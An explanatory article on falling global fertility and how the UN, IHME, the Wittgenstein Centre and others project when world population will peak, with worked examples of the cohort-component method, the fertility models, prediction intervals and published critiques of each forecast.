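Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke (2026), in *Declining Fertility Rates across the World*, calculate that the gap in fertility between the poorest and richest countries has shrunk from three children per woman to less than one over 60 years. Onofri, Berniell and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Latin America's Fertility Decline*, used birth records and censuses to study the region's fall in fertility between 2000 and 2022. They found that most of it came from lower birth rates among women with the same level of education, rather than from women becoming more educated. Younger and less educated women contributed most to the fall.

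An invented country shows how this calculation works. At first, 60% of its women have not finished secondary school and average 3.0 children, while the other 40% average 1.8, so the overall average is 2.52. Twenty years later, only 40% have not finished, and they average 1.9 children while the rest average 1.6, so the overall average is 1.72. If the birth rate within each group had stayed at the midpoint between its old and new values, the increase in secondary schooling would have lowered the overall average by 0.15. The other 0.65 of the 0.80 drop came from women having fewer children than women with the same level of schooling had before.

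More schooling also lowers fertility less once the groups' fertility rates converge. At the start, moving a fifth of the country's women from the first group to the second would have lowered fertility by 0.24 births per woman. At the end, the same shift would lower it by only 0.06. This matters for IHME and the Wittgenstein Centre, whose models use women's education to project fertility.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick considered several other causes of the fall in birth rates. They think smartphones speed up the fall more than they cause it. Higher house prices make owners richer and renters poorer, so they could raise or lower birth rates. That leaves changes in preferences and norms, which the researchers accept "more by elimination than by conviction." Their own guess is modernity itself, meaning a society built around large organisations and formal qualifications. Such a society makes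 it expensive to have a third child and easy to have none. Women's roles outside the home have also changed more than men's roles inside it.

They point out that small changes in individual decisions are enough to produce very low fertility, because a woman who has fewer children must have at least one fewer. Take 100 women, of whom 15 have no children, 15 have one, 45 have two and 25 have three, for an average of 1.8. Suppose the mothers of three stop at two instead, and of the women who would have had two, ten have none and five have one. The average falls to 1.3, although 60 of the women have as many children as before and more than half have two.

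Modernity is hard to test as a cause, since it arrived almost everywhere and includes most of the other explanations. It does fit the finding that births fell among women with little schooling. A mother who left school at 12 still has to pay for the certificates her children need to get a good job. Schooling would then lower fertility by raising what parents expect to spend on their children, as well as through what the mothers themselves learned. Comparisons between more and less educated women would miss the effect of expected spending, because it reaches both groups.

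*Falling Fertility* (Fernández, Berniell and Onofri, 2026) found that fewer people now believe men or women need children to lead a fulfilled life. This belief changed more over a decade than any other attitude studied, and it explained the largest part of the fall in the number of children people intend to have, especially among less educated women. The division of housework and conflicts between work and family mattered little. People may change such beliefs to match the lives they already lead, so the direction of cause is uncertain. *Why Is Fertility Collapsing Globally* reports that births in the United States, Sweden and Finland have also fallen mainly among people with less education, and that the main reason now is that fewer people form couples.

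Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect only a small recovery in fertility, in places where women have merely postponed births. They guess that fertility will stay near 1 in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe, while very religious societies may hold at 1.8. They say that they do not know, and that artificial intelligence or a change in who has children could make the forecast wrong.

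The older explanation still applies in much of Africa, where women with little schooling have about twice as many children as the most educated and many girls leave before secondary school. Keeping those girls in school should lower births, or at least delay them. But birth rates among the least educated could also fall before schools improve, as they did in Latin America. Burkina Faso may be an early example. In the contraception trial there, 83% of the women had never been to school, yet the country's fertility fell by about a quarter between 2010 and 2021.

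## How the United Nations computes its projection

Burkina Faso's population is still growing fast despite falling fertility, because the children of earlier, larger families are now becoming parents. Demographers use the cohort-component method to calculate how a change in birth rates affects a population's size. They follow each cohort, a group of people born at the same time, as it ages, subtract deaths, and add births and migrants. The United Nations has projected individual countries this way since the 1963 edition of its figures, according to its methodology report (United Nations, 2024).

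### Ageing a population by one year

The method starts from an identity:

population at the end of the year = population at the start + births − deaths + immigrants − emigrants

A country full of 25-year-olds will have more births and fewer deaths than one full of 65-year-olds, so demographers do the sum separately for each age. Liu and Raftery (2018), in *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections*, give a simple form:

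people aged a + 1 next year = people aged a this year × share who survive the year + net migrants

newborns = women at each age × birth rate at that age, added up over all ages

Suppose a country has 500,000 people aged 30, 99.8% of them survive the year, and 2,000 more people of that age arrive than leave. It will then have 501,000 people aged 31. The UN repeats this calculation for every year to 2100, for 237 countries and areas, for both sexes and for each year of age up to 130. Before the 2022 edition, it used five-year age groups.

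The UN estimates past populations with the same method it uses to project future ones. Its analysts start from an estimate of each country's population in 1950, carry it forward to the date of a census using estimates of births, deaths and migration, and compare the result with the census count at each age. If the two don't match, they revise those estimates, or sometimes the starting population, and run the calculation again. They also consult records that governments keep for other purposes. For example, the number of infants who have had a third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough gives a minimum number of babies. In many countries, the analysts estimate migration as the growth that births and deaths don't explain. The 2024 population from which the projection starts is therefore partly a product of the method.

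### Population momentum

Demographers often write the calculation as a matrix equation. Raftery, Alkema and Gerland (2014), in *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations*, use this form for women:

n(t+1) = P × n(t) + m

Here n(t) is a column with the number of women in each age group, m is a column of net migrants, and P is a square table of rates. The first row of P gives, for each age group, the number of daughters per woman who are born during the period and survive to its end. The entries just below the diagonal give the share of each group that survives into the next.

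Suppose that a country has 100 women under 25, 70 women aged 25 to 49 and 40 women aged 50 to 74. Nobody migrates and nobody dies before 75. Each woman leaves one surviving daughter as she passes from the youngest group to the middle one. One step of 25 years is then

```
| 1  0  0 |     | 100 |     | 100 |
| 1  0  0 |  ×  |  70 |  =  | 100 |
| 0  1  0 |     |  40 |     |  70 |
```

The 100 youngest women become the new middle group and leave 100 daughters, the 70 women in the middle group become the oldest group, and the 40 oldest die. Repeating this step gives the first three columns of the table. The last two columns show what happens if each woman leaves only 0.75 daughters, roughly the result of 1.6 births per woman.

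| Years from the start | Young, middle and old (1 daughter each) | Total | Young, middle and old (0.75 daughters each) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 70, 40 | 210 | 100, 70, 40 | 210 |
| 25 | 100, 100, 70 | 270 | 75, 100, 70 | 245 |
| 50 | 100, 100, 100 | 300 | 56, 75, 100 | 231 |
| 75 | 100, 100, 100 | 300 | 42, 56, 75 | 173 |

The population grows by 43% even though women have one daughter each, and so exactly replace themselves, from the first day. The youngest group stays at 100 throughout, so all the growth is among older women. As the 40 oldest women die, 70 women and then 100 take their place. This growth, called population momentum, stops once every age group is as large as the youngest group was at the start.

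If each woman has 0.75 daughters, the population still grows by 17% over the first 25 years. It then shrinks, and from the fiftieth year it loses a quarter of its women every 25 years. The world is following a similar course, which is why the UN's projected peak comes decades after global fertility reaches replacement level.

Momentum can also shrink a population. If the same country began with 40 young women, 70 in the middle group and 100 old ones, its population would fall from 210 to 150 and then to 120, even if each woman had one daughter. China and Italy are in this position.

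To measure momentum, the UN runs a scenario in which every country's fertility moves to replacement level in 2024, death rates stay as they are, and nobody migrates. Any growth in that scenario comes from the age structure alone. The UN then compares it with other scenarios to find how much births, deaths and migration add or subtract. In the second case in the table, momentum adds 90 women over 75 years and low fertility removes 127, a net loss of 37. The UN attributes about 79% of the world population growth it projects up to 2054, or roughly 1.4 billion people, to momentum. Forecasters who disagree about future birth rates can therefore agree fairly closely on the population of 2050.

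### How fertility falls

The cohort-component method requires projections of future birth rates, death rates and migration. Fertility matters most, because girls born today will have children before the century ends. Up to the 2008 edition, UN analysts chose one of three preset patterns of fertility decline for each country and assumed fertility would settle at 1.85 births per woman. Later editions use a statistical model instead.

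The model divides a country's history into three phases. In the first, fertility is high and stable or rising. Every country has left that phase. In the second, fertility falls, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as it nears replacement level. The size of each fall depends on the current level of fertility:

fertility next period = fertility now − g(fertility now) + random change

The function g is a double logistic curve, the difference between two S-shaped curves:

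g(f) = d / (1 + e^(−4.39(f − L)/w)) − d / (1 + e^(−4.39(f − H)/v))

In this equation, f is the fertility rate and d is the fastest it can fall in that country. The decline speeds up as fertility falls past the level H and slows as it falls past L. The widths v and w set how gradual these two changes are. The constant 4.39 is twice the natural logarithm of 9, which makes the pace change between 10% and 90% of d across each width.

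In a hypothetical country, d is 0.5 births per five years, H is 6, v is 1, L is 2.5 and w is 2.

| Births per woman now | 6.5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall over the next five years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Starting from 5 births per woman, this country reaches 3.1 after 20 years and 2.0 after 40. If d were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the fall from 5 to 2 would take about 25 years. In a country the size of Nigeria, that difference adds up to a very large number of people.

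Each country's curve has five unknown numbers, and when Raftery and colleagues built the model, most countries had at most twelve five-year periods of data to estimate them from. For a country whose fertility has only just begun to fall, there is almost no evidence of how fast the decline will be at its fastest. The model therefore treats each country's five numbers as draws from a worldwide distribution, and estimates that distribution from all countries at once. Statisticians call this a Bayesian hierarchical model.

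A simplified calculation shows how the two kinds of evidence combine. Suppose that the fastest pace averages 0.5 worldwide and varies between countries with a standard deviation of 0.2, while one country's own record points to 0.9 with a standard error of 0.3. The weight on the country's own record is

0.2² / (0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.31

so the combined estimate is 0.5 + 0.31 × 0.4, or about 0.62. With a longer and clearer record, and a standard error of 0.1, the weight rises to 0.8 and the estimate to 0.82. The projection for a country at the start of its decline thus depends mostly on how fast fertility fell elsewhere, largely in Asia and Latin America. If births in Niger follow a different course, the model will take years of new data to reflect it.

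Since the 2022 edition the UN has used yearly data, which required one more term in the model. Liu, Ševčíková and Raftery (2022), in *Probabilistic Estimation and Projection of the Annual Total Fertility Rate*, found that when fertility falls faster than the curve in one year, it usually does so the next year too. In their model, about 70% of any departure from the curve carries over to the following year. If fertility fell by 0.10 births per woman more than the curve implies this year, it would fall by an extra 0.07 next year, 0.05 the year after, and so on. These later falls add up to about 0.23, but after five years the yearly effect is a sixth of its original size. A sudden drop like Burkina Faso's therefore lowers the projection, but the model does not assume that the country has permanently moved to a faster decline.

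### How fertility recovers

The third phase begins when fertility stops falling. The UN places a country in this phase once its fertility, averaged over five-year periods, has risen twice in a row while below 2 births per woman. By 2023, 39 countries and areas had met this test, including China, Japan, the United States and 31 in Europe. South Korea's fertility has been under 1 for years, but the country is not on the list because it has not had two such rises. Singapore was among the 21 countries on the 2010 list but has since been removed.

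In this phase a first-order autoregressive process replaces the double logistic curve:

fertility next period = μ + ρ × (fertility now − μ) + random change

Here μ is the long-run level and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap from μ that remains after each period. The smaller ρ is, the faster the gap closes.

In the version behind the 2010 edition, μ was 2.1 for every country and ρ was 0.89 per five years. A country with 1.2 births per woman starts 0.9 below the long-run level. After five years the gap is 0.89 × 0.9, or 0.80, and fertility is 1.3. After 25 years

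fertility = 2.1 − 0.9 × 0.89⁵ ≈ 1.6

and after 75 years it is above 1.9. Random changes push individual paths above or below this one. The gap halves roughly every 30 years, so the assumption has little effect on the number of births next year and a large one by 2100.

The demographers Stuart Basten, David Coleman and Baochang Gu objected that the evidence for a recovery came mostly from Europe and that nothing pointed to one in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong or Singapore. Raftery and colleagues did not fully accept the criticism, but they showed how to estimate a separate μ and ρ for each country from the data. This hardly changed the projections for most of the 21 countries, but it lowered Singapore's long-run level from 2.1 to 1.5.

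The 2024 edition uses this more flexible version. Its long-run level averages 1.62 births per woman in 2100 across the 39 countries, with a 95% interval of 1.33 to 1.85. The UN caps the worldwide average of the long-run levels at 2.1 and keeps every simulated path at or above 0.5. ρ also differs between countries, so no single value replaces 0.89. If ρ were still 0.89 but μ were 1.62, a country at 1.2 would reach only about 1.4 after 25 years, instead of 1.6.

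The 1.62 average is not weighted by population, so Jersey counts as much as China. The UN projects a lower rate, about 1.4 births per woman in 2100, for the 63 countries and areas whose populations have already peaked, including China. Both figures imply a recovery from today's lowest rates, but Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026) report in *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* that most past recoveries did not last.

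A country still in the second phase enters the third at a different time and fertility level in each simulated path. In some of Nigeria's paths, fertility stops falling early, at nearly 2 births per woman, and in others it falls well below that.

### Life expectancy and migration

The UN projects women's life expectancy with another double logistic curve, which gives the yearly gain at each level. Gains speed up as vaccines, clean water and basic medicine save children, and slow once most deaths are from diseases of old age. In the countries where people live longest, the gain settles at about 1.25 years per decade. The UN took that figure from Sweden and Norway, where the highest age at which any woman dies has risen at this pace since about 1970. To project men's life expectancy, the UN subtracts a gap from women's, and this gap narrows once women's life expectancy reaches about 75.

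UN analysts also override model results that look implausible. In the 2024 edition, they judged the projected life expectancies too high for 56 countries and areas, including Nigeria and Brazil, and too low for 24, including Japan. They adjusted these projections to resemble those of the leading countries in each region. For countries with severe HIV epidemics, they assumed that the share of adults with the virus would fall to about a tenth of its 2023 level by 2100.

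Longer lives add people, though usually fewer than extra births do. If women in the three-group example lived to 80 instead of 75, the stable population would be 320 instead of 300, about 7% more. Saving young children also adds later births, because girls who survive go on to have children.

Migration is the hardest part to project. The United Nations writes that any long-range assumption about it is "virtually guaranteed to prove incorrect". The 2024 edition was the first to project migration for all countries with a probabilistic model, in which each country's migration rate drifts towards a long-run average, much as fertility does in low-fertility countries. Analysts set many of the details by hand. For Ukraine, they assumed that migration would return to normal by 2026 and that two thirds of the refugees would go home.

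These errors matter much less for the world total than for single countries. Every emigrant is an immigrant somewhere else, and the UN adjusts its figures so that net migration sums to zero each year. Migration changes the world's population only because migrants and their children take on the birth and death rates of the country they move to.

### From simulated futures to the medium scenario

The UN combines these models by simulation. For each country, a computer draws one possible path for fertility, one for life expectancy and one for migration, and runs the cohort-component method to 2100. It does this 2,000 times. It then adds up the countries within each run, which gives 2,000 possible paths for the world's population.

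To find the 95% prediction interval for a given year, analysts sort the 2,000 totals and leave out the lowest and highest 50. For the 80% interval, they leave out 200 at each end. The probability of an event is the share of paths in which it happens. The United Nations estimate of an 80% chance of a peak this century therefore means that the population stops growing before 2100 in about 1,600 of the 2,000 paths.

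The order of the steps matters because adding up the upper limits of all 237 national intervals would give a total that is far too high. It is very unlikely that every country will end up near its own upper limit.

To produce the medium scenario, the UN runs the cohort-component method once, using the average of the simulated fertility paths, the average of the life expectancy paths and the median of the migration paths. The result can differ from both the average and the median of the 2,000 simulated populations. People often describe it as the median, which is close enough for most purposes.

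The three-group example shows why. Suppose that women will average either 0.75 or 1.25 daughters each, with equal probability, so the expected number is 1. After 75 years the population is 173 in the first case and 477 in the second, an average of 325, compared with 300 if women have exactly one daughter each. High fertility adds more people than low fertility removes, because the extra daughters have daughters too.

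The average and the median of the fertility paths can also differ, especially in countries where fertility is still high. Liu and colleagues illustrated the software by projecting Burkina Faso's fertility rate in 2100 with data from the 2019 edition. The median was 1.95 births per woman, and the 95% interval ran from 1.3 to 4.2. The interval extends much further above the median than below it, so the average is raised by a few paths in which fertility almost stops declining.

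### The high and low variants

The UN also publishes a high and a low variant, which journalists sometimes mistake for the limits of a prediction interval. Analysts make them by adding to or subtracting from every country's projected fertility rate. The difference is 0.25 births per woman in 2024, rises to 0.4 in 2029, and is 0.5 from 2034 until the end of the century. For a country at replacement level, the low variant means about 1.6 births per woman and the high variant about 2.6. In the three-group example, these rates correspond to roughly 0.75 and 1.25 daughters, so after 75 years the high variant's population is nearly three times the low variant's.

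These variants have no probabilities. Liu and Raftery note that critics have objected to this since the 1980s, and that adding or subtracting half a child in every period can lead to implausible results. The variants are a better guide for one country than for the world. Raftery and colleagues found that for Egypt, half a child above and below the main projection was close to the limits of the 80% prediction interval for fertility. The resulting range for Egypt's population in 2100 was still wide, from 96 to 184 million.

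In the 2017 edition, the central projection for 2100 was 11.2 billion people, with a 95% prediction interval of 9.5 to 13.2 billion. The low and high variants, which assume fertility half a child below and above the central projection, gave about 7.3 and 16.5 billion. Their range is wider because an error of half a child for the whole world would require every country to be wrong in the same direction for decades. The interval is therefore the better guide to how wrong the world figure could be, while the variants show how much the population depends on fertility. Since half a child makes a difference of several billion people, a much smaller error shared by most countries could still move the total by hundreds of millions.

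### What the intervals leave out

A 95% prediction interval should contain the true value 95 times in 100 if the model and its data are right. The UN's intervals cover the random changes in the model's equations and the uncertainty about their parameters. Since the 2022 edition, they have also covered uncertainty about past fertility. Earlier editions treated past fertility as known, and their intervals were somewhat too narrow. Only about 80 of the world's 200 or so countries have long-standing, reliable registers of births and deaths, according to Liu and Raftery. Elsewhere, estimates come from surveys, which often disagree. In the illustrative run by Liu and colleagues, the 95% range for Nigeria's fertility in 2019, a year already past, was 4.8 to 6.3 births per woman.

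The intervals still treat the starting population, past death rates and past migration as exact, even though Nigeria last held a census in 2006 and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1984. An error in the starting population persists because each step of the method multiplies the numbers from the step before. If a country has 10% fewer people at every age than the UN estimates, its projected population will be about 10% too high in every later year.

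The fertility model uses only past fertility, with no data on schooling, incomes, contraception or beliefs about parenthood, which makes new causes of change harder to allow for. The United Nations acknowledges that it implicitly assumes the conditions behind past declines will persist. It says fertility could fall faster than projected if girls' schooling and family planning spread more quickly than before, and more slowly if progress stalls. Past data include many earlier social changes, so the model's random term covers some surprises of the usual size. It can't cover an unprecedented one, such as a general shift in attitudes that leads large numbers of young people to have no children at all.

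The projection also leaves out most of the catastrophes that population growth might make more likely. The UN excluded the Covid years when it fitted its model of life expectancy, and assumed that countries in crisis, such as Syria, would soon return to their earlier trends. Only a disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people, such as a large nuclear war, would affect the world total as much as ordinary uncertainty about births. A pandemic as deadly as the 1918 influenza would kill about 47 million people a year, while the 95% interval for 2100 in the 2017 edition was 3.7 billion people wide.

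Errors that countries share make the world total more uncertain. Suppose there are 200 countries of equal size and that the error in each one's fertility has a standard deviation of σ. If any two countries' errors have a correlation of r, the standard deviation of the world average is

σ × √(r + (1 − r)/200)

If the countries' errors are independent, they largely cancel and the world figure is off by about 0.07σ. A correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice between any two countries, raises that to 0.32σ, and a correlation of 0.3 raises it to 0.55σ.

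The UN allows for some correlation between countries. Each country's projection draws on information from other countries through the worldwide distribution, and the UN adds further correlation between countries that border each other, lie in the same region or had the same colonial ruler after 1945. These links do not change over time, and they suit a regional event, such as the stall in African fertility decline around 2000, better than a change that reaches every continent within a few years. Recent fertility declines may be that widespread, since Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found downward national trends almost everywhere.

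The model itself could also be wrong, and running more simulations would not reveal it. In all 2,000 paths, each country's fertility follows a double logistic decline and eventually enters a third phase, in which it is pulled towards a long-run level. Ciganda and colleagues point out that the UN originally estimated this pull only from countries where fertility had already recovered, because the rule for entering the third phase excluded countries where it kept falling. If fertility does not recover in most low-fertility countries, nearly all the paths, and therefore the centre of the interval, will be too high by the end of the century.

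No calculation inside the model can say how likely that is, but a rough one can show how much it matters. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the model is badly wrong, and that in that case the 95% interval has only an even chance of containing the true population. The interval then contains it with a probability of

0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.5 ≈ 84%

so the chance of a figure outside the interval is about one in six instead of one in twenty. If the mistake is to assume too much recovery, most of that added risk lies on the low side, with a smaller and earlier peak than the UN projects.

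## Why other forecasters put the peak in the 2050s, 2060s or 2080s

*Long-term population projections* (2024) reports a demographic consensus that population will peak between 2060 and 2090. Forecasters who treat low fertility differently from the UN have projected peaks throughout that range, and some have projected peaks before 2060.

The Wittgenstein Centre is a Vienna research centre linked to the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA). KC, Dhakad and colleagues (2024) present its latest projections in *Updating the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) Global Population and Human Capital Projections*. Swanson and Tayman give the US Census Bureau's figures. The lowest forecasts come from Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick and from the modelling project behind Earth4All's press release, *Global population could peak below 9 billion in 2050s*. The press release puts the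 peak just below 9 billion, while a news report, *Latest research predicts Earth's population peak*, gives 8.6 billion for the same scenario.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Peak year | Peak size (billions) | Size in 2100 (billions) | Long-run births per woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | 2025 | – | at least 10.9 | 10.9 | 1.81 in 2100 |
| United Nations | 2024 | mid-2080s | 10.3 | 10.2 | 1.84 in 2100 |
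| Wittgenstein Centre | 2024 | 2080 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 1.75 by 2200 |
| IHME | 2020 | 2064 | 9.7 | 8.8 | 1.66 in 2100 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | 2026 | 2056 | 9.0 | – | about 1 to 1.8, by region |
| Earth4All | 2023 | about 2050 | 8.6–9.0 | 7 | – |

For 2100, the Census Bureau projects slightly lower fertility than the UN but 0.7 billion more people. Population forecasts therefore depend on how quickly birth rates reach their long-run level, as well as on the level itself. Fernández-Villaverde's estimates of the peak have also varied. Gulf News reported a peak of about 9.2 billion around 2060, and Penn Today's *‘Marry or be fired’ and other global efforts to boost fertility* gave 2055.

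### IHME's model

IHME's date of 2064 comes from a model that predicts fertility from women's schooling and their access to contraception. Vollset and colleagues forecast completed fertility, the average number of children that women born in a given year have by age 50, rather than forecasting the total fertility rate directly.

They chose it because postponed births distort the total fertility rate. Demographers approximate the effect as

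total fertility rate ≈ completed fertility × (1 − r)

where r is the number of years by which mothers' average age rises each year. If women have 1.8 children each and the average age rises by 0.1 years a year, the rate is about 1.62. Once the age stops rising, the rate climbs back to 1.8, although no generation has had more children than the one before. Between 1965 and 2017, the total fertility rate rose in 29% of the yearly records from countries below replacement level, and completed fertility rose in only 14%.

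The central equation is

completed fertility = a + b × met need + s(schooling) + residual

Here a and b are constants, s is a smooth curve, and met need is the share of women wanting to avoid or delay a birth who use modern contraception. Vollset and colleagues measured schooling and met need when each group of women was 25. Together the two variables accounted for 80.5% of the variation in completed fertility between countries and over 48 years. Adding the share of people living in cities improved the fit by only 0.01.

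To make the forecast, the researchers extended each country's past trends in schooling and met need, giving recent years more weight. They used the equation to calculate completed fertility, converted it into birth rates at each age, and ran the cohort-component method from 2017 to 2100 for 195 countries and territories. They repeated the forecast 1,000 times to obtain a range. They also carried forward the residual, which covers everything that schooling and contraception don't explain. If women in a country now have more children than the equation predicts, the researchers assume they will go on doing so until 2100. Vollset and colleagues call this a strong assumption and note that world population would be smaller if countries drifted towards the average instead.

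The model gives 1.41 births per woman in a population where all women have 16 years of schooling and 95% of the need for contraception is met. It projects that world fertility will fall to 2.1 in 2034 and 1.66 in 2100, and that fertility in sub-Saharan Africa will drop below replacement level in 2063. India's population peaks at 1.6 billion in 2048. The 95% interval for world population in 2100 is 6.8 to 11.8 billion, which includes the UN's projection of 10.2 billion.

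The forecast depends heavily on schooling and access to contraception. In a scenario where both improve slowly, the population reaches 13.6 billion in 2100 and is still growing. In another, where every country meets the UN's 2030 targets for both, it peaks in 2046 and falls to 6.3 billion by 2100.

These scenarios treat the fitted relationship as cause and effect, which the trials of schooling and free contraception only partly support. The close fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because schooling rose and fertility fell almost everywhere for decades, so the two would correlate closely even if something else caused both. When births fall among women with the same schooling, as they recently did in Latin America, the equation leaves much of the drop unexplained.

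### Objections and IHME's reply

In August 2021 *The Lancet* published several letters about the forecast. In *Trends in population health and demography*, Maaløe, Housseine and colleagues (2021) objected that the model left out survival at birth, which matters because parents who see their babies survive plan smaller families. In another letter, Jane O'Sullivan of the University of Queensland noted that the model showed fertility in sub-Saharan Africa falling faster from 2006, but UN data did not. She attributed the discrepancy to the 25-year gap between measuring schooling and counting children, which could hide the slowdown that began in the late 1990s.

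The demographers Stuart Gietel-Basten and Tomas Sobotka wrote the broadest critique, with a list of co-signatories. They said that some of the starting data differed substantially from UN and national figures, that the migration results seemed contradictory, and that the future of met need for contraception was highly uncertain. They also objected to how IHME forecast fertility. Women born between 1969 and 2002 had not finished having children, so IHME estimated part of their completed fertility. It then used those estimates, along with observed data, to forecast the fertility of women born between 2003 and 2085. Most of the mothers who determine whether the population peaks in 2064 belong to this later group, so the peak date depends on a forecast based partly on earlier estimates.

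Some of the country results look strange. Latvia's population falls from 1.95 million to 0.43 million by 2100, while Samoa's grows from 0.2 million to more than a million, with women still having about 4.5 children each. Errors in such small countries hardly affect the world total, but they suggest that the model can extrapolate too far from an unusual starting point.

Gietel-Basten and Sobotka both declared that they had worked on the Wittgenstein Centre's forecasts, a competing series. They considered IHME's assumptions about life expectancy too pessimistic. In a reply under the same title, Vollset, Smith and colleagues (2021) defended their data and models as transparent and peer-reviewed. They wrote that mortality has almost no effect on population, and that they might have been too optimistic about life expectancy, given rising obesity and the recent slowdown in life expectancy gains.

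IHME is largely right about mortality. It forecasts 2.17 billion fewer births between 2017 and 2100 than the UN's 2019 projections, but the two differ by only 82 million deaths. The objections to its fertility forecast are more serious.

The Population Reference Bureau (PRB) examined IHME's forecast for Africa. In 2018, 39 of the 50 countries with the highest fertility were in sub-Saharan Africa. IHME forecasts that only nine of those 39 will still be in the top 50 in 2100, and that eight will be among the 50 lowest. In the UN's 2019 projections, 33 stay in the top 50 and none falls into the bottom 50. PRB points to research showing that schooling and contraception lower fertility less in Africa than elsewhere, partly because many African women use contraception to space births rather than to stop having them. If so, an equation with the same coefficients for every country would make African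 fertility fall too fast.

Joel Cohen (2020), a mathematical biologist who studies population, was less critical and thought the study offered fruitful new ways to approach policy questions. The Spanish demographer Teresa Castro Martín noted that the UN and Wittgenstein Centre projections remain the most widely used, although IHME's get more publicity.

*Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100*, which IHME published in 2024, put world fertility at 2.23 births per woman in 2021, 1.83 in 2050 and 1.59 in 2100. IHME's 2020 study had forecast 1.66 for 2100. The 2020 study estimated that 0.1 fewer births per woman in countries already below replacement would mean 528 million fewer people in 2100. If the new forecast were 0.07 lower throughout that period, it would remove up to about 370 million people, leaving roughly 8.4 billion. The 2064 peak date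 still comes from the 2020 study.

### The Wittgenstein Centre's projections by education

The Wittgenstein Centre projects the population of 200 countries by age, sex and six levels of schooling, from none to post-secondary. Climate researchers use its figures widely because they are part of the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five scenarios for how societies might develop. In the central one, SSP2, existing trends continue and the world's population peaks at 10.13 billion in 2080.

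Expert judgement plays a much larger part here than in the UN's or IHME's model. For 63 low-fertility countries, the researchers draw a straight line from recent birth rates to a level experts chose for 2050, in some cases with an intermediate value for 2030. China's fertility, for example, rises from 1.1 births per woman in 2022 to 1.2 in 2030 and 1.4 in 2050. After 2050, every country's fertility moves slowly towards 1.75 births per woman and reaches it by 2200.

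Fertility had fallen faster than the experts expected in 30 low-fertility countries, so KC and colleagues dropped the old values for 2030 but left most of the 2050 values unchanged. Where fertility had fallen further than expected, it must therefore rise more steeply to reach the same 2050 value, so the projected recovery is an assumption rather than a finding.

The projection accounts for schooling through differences in fertility between education groups. The researchers assume that these differences narrow to fixed ratios once a country's fertility reaches 1.8 children per woman. Women with no more than primary schooling then have 1.42 times as many children as women with post-secondary schooling. The ratio is 1.35 for lower secondary and 1.14 for upper secondary.

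Suppose post-secondary women have 1.6 children each and the three less-educated groups have about 2.27, 2.16 and 1.82. If those three groups each make up 30% of women and the post-secondary group 10%, the average is 2.04. If the shares change to 5%, 15%, 40% and 40%, the average falls to 1.81, although each group's birth rate is unchanged. In SSP2 the researchers adjust the groups' birth rates so that total births match the experts' path, so schooling affects which groups have the children more than it affects the total. Schooling has more influence in the other storylines, which combine faster or slower schooling with different birth rates within each group and give between 7.4 and 14.5 billion people in 2100.

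The centre's projected peak has become higher and later over time. The 2013 edition put it at 9.4 billion people in 2070, and the 2018 edition put it at 9.7 billion in the same year. One reason for the changes is that the population in 2020 was larger than the 2013 edition had projected. Another is that mortality has fallen in Africa and births there have declined more slowly than expected. The centre's projection for Africa's population in 2100 rose from 2.6 billion in the 2013 edition to 3.6 billion in the 2023 edition. The UN's projected world total fell over the same years, so the two series are now much closer.

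Roger Pielke, a political scientist who writes about climate scenarios, objects to basing all climate research and policy on one institution's population figures. He considers a mid-century peak "eminently plausible".

In November 2026, Samir KC extended the projections to 2300. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) reports that in the central projection the population falls by only 2.4% between 2080 and 2100, but then by 58% over the next two centuries, to 4.2 billion. KC also tried long-run fertility levels of 1.50 and 2.00 births per woman in place of 1.75. By a rough calculation that assumes 30-year generations and a replacement level of 2.07, a population keeps about 34% of its size after a century at 1.50, 57% at 1.75 and 89% at 2.00.

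*Humanity after the peak*, a preprint by KC, argues that research on slow processes such as sea-level rise needs population figures beyond 2100. The other storylines' projections for that period range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion people. KC left out SSP4, a storyline of lasting inequality, because the method makes all countries converge.

### How a small change in births moves the peak

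The population curve is very flat near its peak. In the Wittgenstein Centre's central projection, births exceed deaths by 70 million in 2065–70, by 38 million in 2070–75 and by 4 million in 2075–80. In 2080–85, deaths exceed births by 26 million. The population stays within about 1% of its peak from 2065 to 2090, so a small change in births can shift the peak by many years.

For the peak to come in the early 2070s, births at that time would have to be 7% lower than projected. Fertility would have to be lower than projected by only about half that percentage, because each woman would have fewer children and, a generation later, there would be fewer women to have them. The table shows how far below the Wittgenstein path fertility would have to be, from 2025 onwards, to bring the peak forward.

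| Peak | Births below the path by then | Fertility below the path | At 2.2 births per woman | Peak size (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2070s | 7% | 3.5% | 0.08 | 9.8 |
| Late 2060s | 12% | 6% | 0.14 | 9.6 |
| Early 2060s | 17% | 10% | 0.22 | 9.4 |
| Late 2050s | 23% | 15% | 0.32 | 9.1 |

The calculation is approximate, but the last row comes close to Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's 9.0 billion in 2056. A lasting difference of about a third of a child per woman is enough to move the peak by more than twenty years.

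Estimates of today's fertility differ by enough to affect when population is projected to peak. Swanson and Tayman list current world estimates of 2.2 births per woman from PRB, 2.25 from the UN and 2.29 from the Census Bureau. If the gap of 0.09 between the highest and lowest lasted for the rest of the century, it would move the peak by almost a decade.

A gap between two estimates of current fertility may not last. In a country where fertility is falling by 0.1 births per woman a year, an estimate that is 0.1 too high is only one year behind, and the gap eventually closes if both paths lead to the same long-run level. Low fertility today moves the peak by decades only if it means that fertility will also be lower later. Forecasters who cite the latest birth figures as evidence for an early peak are usually claiming that it does.

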